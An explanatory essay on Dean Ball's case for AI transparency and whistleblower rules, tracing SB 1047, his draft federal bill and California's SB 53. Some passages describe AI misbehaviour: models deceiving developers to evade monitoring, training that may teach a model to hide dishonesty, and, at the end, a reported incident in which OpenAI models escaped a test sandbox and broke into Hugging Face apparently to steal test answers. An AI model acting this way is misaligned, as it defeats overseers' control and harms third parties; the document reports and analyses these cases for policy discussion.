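# Dean Ball's case for transparency and whistleblower rules as light-touch regulation of frontier AI

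## What did Ball propose in 2024, and what was he responding to?

Dean W. Ball is an American writer on artificial intelligence policy. He argues that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, should have to tell the public how they handle dangerous capabilities, and that the law should protect insiders who report a serious danger or a broken commitment. He published an early version of this proposal in October 2024 with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. A little over two weeks earlier, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a far more demanding AI safety bill that Ball had opposed and Kokotajlo had supported.

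When Ball made his proposal in 2024, he worked for neither the government nor an AI company. He was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, and he criticized SB 1047 mostly in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. From April to August 2025 he advised the White House on AI, as MeriTalk reported. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, which announced the move in *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025). In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he announced that he would join OpenAI on July 6, 2026, to lead a new policy team. By August he was writing for that team's blog, starting with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026).

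### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and amended it several times. The last version, recorded in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power, as well as some expensive modifications of those models. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that kill many people or do at least $500 million in damage, and a few other harms of similar gravity.

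Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol, which the developer had to publish in redacted form, was SB 1047's version of a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and the bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, the developer also had to hire a private, independent auditor every year to check its compliance. It had to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine what it can do), to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Later laws and drafts use the term "critical safety incident", and each defines it differently.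 A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the detailed regulations.

Under American common law, which judges developed over time, people are already liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. SB 1047 would also have written a duty of reasonable care into statute for these models, and the Attorney General could have sued before anyone was harmed. For violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, that would have meant up to about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

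Ball's objections changed as the bill's text did. The early version required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. In an email published as Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he replied that nobody can easily guarantee how others will use a general-purpose tool. In Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, he added that developers would be held responsible for what strangers did with models they downloaded, and that this would make it nearly impossible to release a frontier model's weights openly.

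The final text had no perjury clause, and Ball gave Wiener some credit for the late amendments, but he was still unpersuaded. A few days after the veto, he told two law professors on a podcast, published as *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for models that change this fast, or what it would take for a model to "materially enable" a harm. He also could not see how models released openly three or four years later could comply. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyzing an earlier version, had called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. That threshold answers the worry about small companies, but it does not really address Ball's complaint that the few companies above it could not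 tell what the law required of them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message Newsom (2024) objected that it looked only at the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Ball found the message contradictory, but he thought Newsom had a point about thresholds. OpenAI's o1 models, two weeks old at the time, got top scores by computing longer before each answer, and they apparently fell below the bill's training threshold. (One way around this problem is entity-based regulation, in which the rules attach to the company developing AI and not to each model or use.)

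On the same podcast, Ball said that policy should for now aim at transparency and insight before any pre-emptive regulation. He wanted to keep the published safety plans and the whistleblower protections, and he thought audits might be worth having. He would have preferred Congress to enact such ideas. Federal law would have preempted, or overridden, SB 1047 wherever the two conflicted.

### The argument of the TIME article

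Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years, largely on forecasting and policy. He left in April 2024, having lost hope that the company would act responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the best humans at every task. He refused to sign exit papers that would have barred him from criticizing OpenAI, at the risk of losing equity worth millions of dollars. After a public outcry, the company changed its policy and he kept the equity. He and Ball told this story and explained their joint proposal in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball said there that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what 2024 would be like had been so accurate that he could not easily dismiss Kokotajlo's warnings about catastrophe.

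Ball and Kokotajlo published their proposal in TIME on October 15, 2024, as *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They started from the disagreement among forecasters, some of whom expected AI to matter about as much as word processing over the following decade, while others expected machines more capable than people. The evidence that might settle the question was accumulating inside a handful of companies that rarely published their research anymore. Those companies said that AI policy should be decided through democratic deliberation, but Ball and Kokotajlo answered that such deliberation is impossible when the public, and even many experts, do not know what the companies are building.

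They feared in particular that a misinformed public might pass "clueless laws" that do more harm than good, or might do nothing when a response was warranted. They also saw a danger to self-government if companies built world-changing systems more or less in secret, with only their own staff and perhaps a few senior officials aware of them. The authors thought the world was already uncomfortably close to that.

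The argument assumes that better-informed people make better laws. The article offers no evidence for this, but the fight over SB 1047 lends it some support. As Ball told Rozenshtein and colleagues, that fight was fundamentally a dispute about how capable AI would become, and people inside the leading companies knew a good deal about that question that he did not.

### The four measures

**Disclosure of new capabilities.** Ball proposed that developers tell the public when they first observe that a model has reached a major new capability, which could be well before the model goes on sale. They would not have to reveal how they achieved it. A developer might also stay anonymous if the announcement came through the AI Safety Institute, then the federal government's body for testing advanced AI. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ball gave the example of Anthropic, which ranks its models by safety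 level. Under his proposal, the company would say when it first had a model at level 3. Each developer's own safety plan would determine what it had to disclose, so developers would have to publish their plans, and a company with lax thresholds would have less to announce.

**Publication of model specifications.** A model specification is a document stating how a developer intends its model to behave and which instructions take priority. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published such documents, and Ball and Kokotajlo wanted all developers to be expected to do the same. Users could then tell a malfunction from a design choice, and outsiders could spot mistakes in the document. Their most important reason was the democratic one, that people deserve to know what goals the AI systems around them have been trained to follow. They set no timetable and, unlike with the next measure, mentioned no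 redactions.

Kokotajlo explained on the podcast why this mattered so much to him. OpenAI's document ranks the company's instructions first, then those of the business that builds an app on the model, then the user's. Companies often tell a model to keep the higher-level instructions secret. He found this merely silly in 2024, but terrifying to imagine with AGI, when everyone might be taking advice from a system whose real agenda only a few people knew. The host, Nathan Labenz, wondered whether a company could avoid the rule by training its model just to please users and declaring that it had no specification. Ball doubted it, because getting a model to behave as intended is a large part of making a product that works.

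Ball proposed that developers publish safety cases. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a given model will not cause catastrophe. Ball distinguished it from the safety plan, which covers the whole company. Because the cases would also cover internal models, developers could redact the public versions to protect intellectual property. Scientists and the public would read the cases and respond, but no regulator would have to approve them.

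The safety cases would not have to be very good at first. Kokotajlo said a single paragraph would do for GPT-4, explaining that people worry about AI taking over the world and this model is too dumb for that. As models improved, the public would ask harder questions, the company's press office would pass them on to the researchers, and the document would grow. Some critics had accused him of "safety washing", because other industries use the term "safety case" for something far more rigorous. They had a point. Under this proposal a company could publish a feeble safety case, take some criticism for it and carry on, so the proposal depends on whether the criticism hurts the company.

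Ball and Kokotajlo proposed the whistleblower protections in the last version of SB 1047 as a starting point and drafted no new ones. They judged those clauses "reasonably close to the ideal."

### What the whistleblower clauses said

Whistleblower protections make it illegal to punish workers who report specified dangers or violations. Under the text in AGORA, a developer could not stop employees from giving information to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for it. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's safety requirements or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover and even if the employer had broken no law, which matters because much of what worries insiders in the field is legal.

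The clauses protected corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. An early draft had covered even Anthropic's janitors and the people serving lunch at OpenAI, Ball recalled to Rozenshtein and colleagues, and Anthropic had complained that this was too broad. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who used it, and report the complaints every quarter to directors and officers whom the complaints did not implicate. Current and former insiders at AI companies had asked for such protection in an open letter in June 2024, and the National Law Review judged that the bill took "notable steps" toward meeting their concerns.

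Unlike the other three measures, the whistleblower measure would inform the government of a problem first. The public would learn of it only if the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner decided that releasing the complaint, minus its confidential parts, served the public interest. Ball favored this approach because, he said on The Cognitive Revolution, an employee can rarely prove such a claim without revealing company secrets. He thought the law should therefore protect private reports to the government, not leaks.

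Taking the whistleblower clauses out of SB 1047 leaves a gap, because their first ground for reporting refers to safety duties that Ball and Kokotajlo did not propose to revive. Ball answered that the published safety plan would replace those duties. If a company departed from its plan, an employee could go to the government and substantiate the claim. This works if a statute requires companies to follow their plans, but if a plan is only a promise, it is less clear what the government could do with the report.

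### One proposal, two purposes

According to the article, each measure could be a law or a voluntary commitment, and each would help on its own. Ball and Kokotajlo recommended transparency as "lower-downside" and more likely to win wide support than other possible regulations. Neither of them wrote that transparency was all AI would ever need.

On the podcast, Ball thought the next couple of years should be largely a period of self-governance, with disclosure improving everyone's incentives. He was not sure that all four measures were necessary, but he called whistleblower protection essential because it would provide the enforcement that government audits and investigations provide elsewhere. Kokotajlo, by contrast, wanted regulation that takes decisions about frontier AI away from the companies. He put transparency first because it would lay the groundwork for stronger rules later.

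Kokotajlo also hoped for more from whistleblowing than Ball did. He most favored an anonymous hotline to government experts, for cases in which no one has broken a promise but a technical decision looks dangerous. Suppose a company catches its model being dishonest and trains it until the signs disappear. The training may have fixed the problem or taught the model to hide it, and Kokotajlo did not want a few people with a large financial stake to decide alone which had happened.

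Labenz pointed out to Ball and Kokotajlo that a company could push out the people likely to talk. Ball conceded that he was betting that enough of the people who really matter at these companies, perhaps 250 by his guess, are both honest and hard to replace. Kokotajlo agreed that the protections were not a complete solution. Labenz then asked why outsiders should not inspect the training process as well. Kokotajlo was entirely in favor and expected Ball to refuse, but Ball wanted private evaluators to do the checking. He compared them to marine insurance, which merchants developed over centuries to manage the risk of losing a ship. He objected to giving the job to the government, which he expected to fuss over whether AI said anything offensive and to neglect the serious risks.

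## Why does Ball prefer disclosure to safety rules, and what would his own bill require?

Ball's reluctance to put government inspectors inside AI companies is part of a wider argument about timing. He thinks that the dangers of frontier AI are real enough for the law to address now, but that nobody knows enough yet to write good safety rules. For now, he would let developers decide how to manage the dangers, require them to tell the public their decisions, and rely on the courts to compensate people who are harmed.

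In 2024, Ball suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cyber risks, but he was too unsure of the timing and nature of the threat to support SB 1047. He said publicly that he would change his mind if models learned to reflect on their own work, catch mistakes and backtrack. A few weeks with OpenAI's o1 convinced him they had, and a year later he supported SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, as he explained in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*. In October 2025, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that there was enough real-world evidence that frontier models could meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. He still could not predict how, when or how badly this would go wrong, so he settled on "modest policy action."

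Ball's evidence that nobody can write safety rules yet comes largely from places that have tried. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described the European Union's AI Act as 110 pages of telling companies to do a good job. When the companies ask what a good job is, he said, the officials ask them what they think. He sees the same problem in Colorado, which modeled a law partly on the European one and had to delay it repeatedly.

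Future models make the problem harder. Today's models do not really learn new skills on the job, and Ball does not know how developers will fix that. They might give models an enormous working memory, which would not change much about how to regulate them. Or they might build models that update their own weights as they work, in which case a safety test before release might reveal little about the same model a month later. Ball does not want a law that assumes either approach.

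Ball worries about guessing wrong because regulation is path dependent, meaning that early choices constrain later ones. His usual example is SB 1047's threshold for training compute, which he says was outdated before Newsom vetoed the bill. He also worries that interest groups would try to use a new regulator for their own protection. He told 80,000 Hours that teachers' unions, actors and therapists will all want protection from AI, and that they would try to get it through a frontier safety board. This is a prediction, but he could point to Nevada and Illinois, which had already barred chatbots from providing mental health services.

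The thresholds and definitions in a disclosure law can become outdated just as easily as those in a safety law. But a bad disclosure rule mostly creates extra paperwork for a company, while a bad safety rule could force it to keep using an inferior method. Ball also expects the paperwork to be a light burden, because most frontier developers already write safety frameworks and the companies concerned are among the richest in history.

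### His change of heart about the courts

Ball relies on the courts to compensate people harmed by AI, because disclosure rules don't, but earlier in 2025 he argued that courts were the wrong place to govern AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed, Part II*, he imagined a struggling company that tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and one of them defames a competitor. The company, the startup that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model might all be to blame. Ball expected the competitor to go after whoever had the most money, probably the model's developer. He thought the jury would see the victim but overlook the benefits of AI, which are spread thinly across the economy. He pointed out that America had largely shielded railroads, telephone networks, electricity companies and internet providers from liability for what their customers did. In the Foundation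 for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he warned that lawsuits could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt."

By October he was writing of a "change of heart." In a favorable essay for the online magazine Big Think, his main point was that courts can respond to a harm that no legislature foresaw. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, could sue OpenAI without waiting for anyone to pass an AI law. Ball told 80,000 Hours that the European AI Act, SB 1047, President Biden's executive order on AI and even the AI strategy Ball had drafted for the White House all failed to mention children's safety. OpenAI still started rolling out parental controls, which he attributed to its exposure to lawsuits.

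Ball also likes that courts can loosen rules as well as tighten them. When trains began killing livestock in the nineteenth century, precedent would mostly have required railroads to fence their tracks, but courts in the Northern states made farmers responsible for the fencing instead. He thinks regulatory agencies too often only tighten rules. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who has written with Ball, argues that negligence law also suits general-purpose models because it takes more account than other liability rules of a risky activity's benefits to outsiders. This partly addresses Ball's earlier worry about juries.

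Ball's change of heart seems narrower than it sounds. He still wrote in Hyperdimensional that a healthy AI industry may eventually need a profoundly different liability law. In early 2025 he was asking how to govern a technology that most of the economy would run on, and by the fall he was asking what to do for the next few years.

Courts have an obvious weakness even over a few years. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball is a fellow, notes that judges and juries without technical expertise set the standard of care, and only after someone has been injured. Ball himself concedes a bigger problem, which he told 80,000 Hours is the "canonical argument for regulation." If a company's model helped someone cause a pandemic, the damages would far exceed everything the company owned. It would go bankrupt whether or not it had taken a few more precautions, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason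 to take them.

Safety frameworks exist to prevent mass casualties, and preventing them has to depend mostly on disclosure, with little help from the courts.

Ball told Wiblin, the podcast's host, that publishing a safety framework makes a company think harder, partly because a court may later use the document to judge its conduct. In Hyperdimensional, he had imagined a plaintiff's lawyer using such a document to prove that the company knew about the danger. Both effects are plausible, and a cautious company might respond to the legal risk by keeping its framework vague.

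### What if the evidence comes too late?

On 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin raised the obvious objection with Ball that governments may not have time to put rules in place if they wait until a risk has arrived. Passing rules early would also let them see what works and make corrections, as a technology company does with a new product. And because AI keeps changing, the clarity Ball is waiting for may never come.

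Ball replied that a democratic government is meant to be reactive, responding to the impulses of the people. He made an exception for threats that are already well defined. Mathematicians have very good reason to think that quantum computers will break today's encryption, so replacing it now makes sense. He put parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same category. For pandemics he wants several layers of defense, including safeguards on the models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, disease surveillance and faster vaccine production. Most of these defenses would help even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than he fears.

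Earlier in the interview, Wiblin asked how Ball could worry so much about the future and still oppose most regulation. Ball answered that his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement and so creating the world people were trying to avoid. Openly released models, for example, might prevent a few AI companies from becoming overwhelmingly powerful, and a safety rule that made such models impractical would remove that check. He admitted that they might also turn out to be terrible, and he did not think anyone knew enough to say.

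This is a fair point about bad laws, but it does not answer Wiblin's objection. Doing nothing can also lock in a bad arrangement, as a reader commented under Hyperdimensional's post. The reader added that Ball himself expected AI politics to become coarser and more populist, which could make a sensible law harder to pass later. Ball's own record is mixed evidence. He said in advance what would change his mind, and later he did change it. He also told Wiblin that no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented, but a year or so without one is weak evidence about a risk that everyone involved considers rare.

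### The draft bill

Ball published his own federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, in October 2025. It has two disclosure requirements, each with its own threshold.

A developer would have to publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 36 months. The framework would cover risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model largely on its own, or a model's escape from control. The developer would have to explain:

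- which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do when it finds them
- when it would stop training or releasing a model
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft
- how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally
- when it brings in outside experts, and which executive is accountable

That level of detail should make it harder to get away with a vague framework.

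The model specification requirement would apply to developers that average at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, if minors can be expected to use their products. It would also apply to any developer of a language model made primarily for children. The specification would have to list the rules that no user can override and explain whose instructions win when instructions conflict, which was Kokotajlo's concern in 2024. The developer would have to keep a public archive of old versions, with reasons for each change, and add an annex on how it protects minors.

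In Hyperdimensional, Ball used two companies to explain the separate thresholds. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, probably does not spend enough on research to need a safety framework, but he thought it likely had enough users to need a model specification, though he gave no figures. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research and plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence. The public has an obvious interest in how it handles the dangers, but a specification for a product nobody can use would be pointless. SB 1047's threshold was based on the training of individual models, so it would not have captured this difference. Ball told 80,000 Hours that research spending is also hard to hide, because companies already track it for tax purposes and have an incentive to overstate it.

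Developers could redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They would have to explain any redactions and keep the full version for five years. Ball's bill would not require them to send that version to the government, although an agency investigating the company could presumably demand it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce the disclosure requirements. It would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice and could seek civil penalties or a court order. Developers would get 30 days to fix minor technical defects.

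Under another short section of the bill, courts hearing a lawsuit over harm from AI should consider how the developer distributed the model and who actually controlled the system at the time. This addresses Ball's old complaint about blaming developers for what strangers do with downloaded models, but it would not create a defense or a presumption either way.

### What the draft leaves out

Ball's bill would require a developer to publish a framework describing what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold, and the FTC could punish it for failing to publish one. The bill would not require the developer to follow that framework. If a developer published a good framework and then ignored it, the FTC might argue that the broken safety promise deceived consumers, but it would have to win that argument under existing law.

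Incident reporting has a similar gap. The draft bill requires a developer's framework to include commitments to report critical safety incidents externally, and to report faster when lives are at risk, but it names no agency to receive the reports and sets no deadline. SB 1047 had specified both. The draft defines these incidents broadly, including stolen weights, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls outside a test, and the first time a model reaches a dangerous capability. The last of these is close to what Ball and Kokotajlo, writing in TIME, wanted disclosed.

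The draft also omits safety cases and, more surprisingly, the whistleblower protections that Ball had called essential in 2024. He did not explain this second omission in the draft or in the Hyperdimensional post that introduced it. When Wiblin asked him on 80,000 Hours why he favored both transparency and whistleblower protections, he talked only about transparency. One guess is that he thought SB 53's protections for workers were enough, since his bill would probably have left them in place. Without such protections, the FTC would have a harder time learning that a company was not following its published framework.

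### Three years without some state laws

In return for disclosure, developers would get a three-year "learning period." During that time, states could not adopt or enforce laws that put new obligations on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The preemption would then expire, but the federal disclosure requirements would be permanent.

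States would keep their general consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws, as well as the common law, so a family like the Raines could still sue. States could also regulate the people who use AI. Ball explained in Hyperdimensional that a state could restrict how therapists use a chatbot or ban it from schools, but could not make the developer change the chatbot just for that state.

Ball thinks the number and variety of state bills will slow AI down even if they don't contradict one another. He told 80,000 Hours that he cared about preemption much more because of laws protecting professions from AI than because of bills like SB 53. Yet his draft would also bar state disclosure mandates, and its ban on enforcement could cover parts of SB 53, which California had only just enacted. Developers would then follow his bill's disclosure rules in place of those parts.

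Preemption is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If nobody knows which rules work, one way to find out is to let states try different ones. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock made a related criticism, that preemption works best when people already agree on the right rules. Ball conceded that they did not, and that it is difficult to choose which state laws to displace before settling on a national policy. He answered that AI is too new for most legislation, by the states or by Congress, and that three years of restraint would give everyone time to think.

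### Ball's months in the White House

Much of this thinking overlaps with Ball's work at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. Ball recounted in Hyperdimensional that he was the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy, and led the drafting of the executive orders that President Trump signed when announcing the plan on July 23. Trump also called that day for a federal standard that would override state AI rules. Ball supported that goal, but by the time he published his bill, he had become more doubtful about its political prospects.

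Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that his model specification requirement built on a disclosure idea in Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." His bill would extend that idea to products used by the public. He wanted developers to disclose any political or cultural bias they had deliberately built in, but the law would take no position on what a model's values should be.

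The Action Plan also dealt with frontier risks. Ball told 80,000 Hours that it identified biosecurity and cybersecurity as areas where the government should prepare, and Wiblin credited it with supporting technical safety research. Some critics complained that it was a "no regrets" document that avoided hard tradeoffs. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that "no regrets" was exactly the right approach, because the government should start with measures that make sense however AI develops.

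In 2026 he was less satisfied with what he had achieved inside the government. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that he had raised catastrophic risk as a staffer and in his contributions to the Action Plan, but that some officials and prominent outside allies had spent the past year playing it down, ignoring it or mocking it. A draft executive order that leaked after he left had called such risk a "purely speculative suspicion." These officials and allies saw modest state transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes the laws were meant to prevent. Ball regretted that he had not been able to counter their advice more forcefully, and he accepted blame for it.

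This is only his account, but it strengthens Wiblin's objection. Ball's approach depends on officials responding when the evidence changes, and he says some of the most influential people around the administration were telling it not to worry.

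## How has California's SB 53 tested the idea?

California's SB 53 is the nearest thing to a test of Ball's idea, since Congress has not passed his bill or any other comprehensive AI law. Senator Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, drawing on a report that Newsom had commissioned from a group of experts. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

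### What the law requires

The enacted text, which AGORA published as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

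SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping control. The required topics resemble those in the bill Ball published a few weeks later, but unlike Ball's draft, SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Developers may rewrite their frameworks at any time if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

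SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a safety case, and the law does not require a model specification.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted the public to learn of major new capabilities while a model was still inside the company, but these summaries are confidential, so only a few state officials might learn of such capabilities from them.

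Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm
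- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behavior

The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, misleads people about its safety practices or breaks its own framework. For the smallest large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. That is too small to deter companies much, so the law relies, as Ball's proposal did, on embarrassment and the threat of private lawsuits.

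The special whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

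### What the legislature took out

In July 2025 the bill still required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped them shortly before the final votes, as the AI newsletter Transformer reported in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The version Transformer described protected independent contractors and other outside collaborators who blew the whistle, but the enacted law protects only employees. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, published in the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) attributed the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying.

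These cuts make each other worse. Transformer observed that without audits, catching a company that broke its commitments would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The final text also gave fewer insiders special protection.

Ball still thought the bill was worth passing, though he doubted that it would reassure many people. The average American, he said, would not trust AI companies more because they had to disclose how they handle biological risks, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." In early September he told Transformer that he was about 75 percent confident Newsom would sign it by the end of the month, and Newsom signed it on September 29. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) quoted him calling the bill and its New York counterpart "technically sophisticated" and saying they showed a mostly clear understanding of what developers can do. This was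 high praise from Ball, whose main complaint about SB 1047 had been that developers could not tell how to comply.

### Too weak, or too much paperwork?

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check what companies publish about themselves. As the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and enforcement depends on press reports, insiders' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough." SB 53 does punish materially false statements, so a company that lies in a transparency report takes a legal risk, but the risk is small if no outsider can detect the lie.

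The law also sets no minimum standard for a framework. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Because the Attorney General can penalize a company for breaking its own promises, SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. The public broadcaster KQED reported, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakening or abandoning promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. The report does not tie this retreat to SB 53, and competition seems at least as likely a cause. Ball could fairly answer that outsiders spotted the retreat, which is how disclosure should work, but the attention does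 not seem to have reversed it so far.

The whistleblower rules drew a similar complaint. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose jobs include managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who runs training jobs may not be covered if she reports a legal but dangerous shortcut. If the shortcut broke SB 53, she could still rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which the new law leaves intact. But Kokotajlo worried most about dangerous decisions that break no rule. Many of the roughly 250 people Ball thought really mattered at these companies also presumably build models and do not manage incidents.

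Wiener defended the compromise to KQED by saying he needed a meaningful bill that the governor would also sign. Given the governor's veto of SB 1047, that is a reasonable defense of voting for the compromise, but it does little to show that the narrower protections are enough.

Investors and some AI companies made the opposite complaint. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players", as Project Liberty reported. According to Transformer, others in the industry told Wiener's office that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and lead to a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a narrower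 version of this proposal, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as California's.

The text of SB 53 gives little support to the complaint about startups. The law applies to a startup only if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Until its revenue passes $500 million, such a startup only has to publish the basic transparency report, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers among its safety staff. Developers can redact trade secrets.

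The burden looks light even for the large companies, although the only numbers are rough guesses. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute asked several leading AI models to estimate the work needed to comply with an earlier version of New York's similar law. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. The highest estimate equals the work of about one and a half full-time employees. Even if the estimates were ten times too low, a company with half a billion dollars in revenue could afford the staff. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, called SB 53 a better first step than SB 1047 and said its value would depend on how the state carried it out.

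### The first year

Official figures on SB 53 will not appear before 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized totals of critical safety incidents and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any have been filed. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

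More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter calling for slower development, Mission Local reported, and an Anthropic researcher quit over safety. But SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, so these public protests do not show whether anyone has used the law.

An early dispute over compliance concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the website Intelligibberish claimed in *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) that the company had rated the model high-risk under its own framework and then argued that the framework's safeguards did not apply. This is weak evidence of a violation, but it illustrates a problem with enforcing promises that companies write for themselves. Before the Attorney General can show that a developer broke its framework, he has to establish what the framework means, and the developer will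 have its own interpretation.

SB 53's biggest test came that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, in a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models used an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the hacking test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI, and OpenAI came forward five days later.

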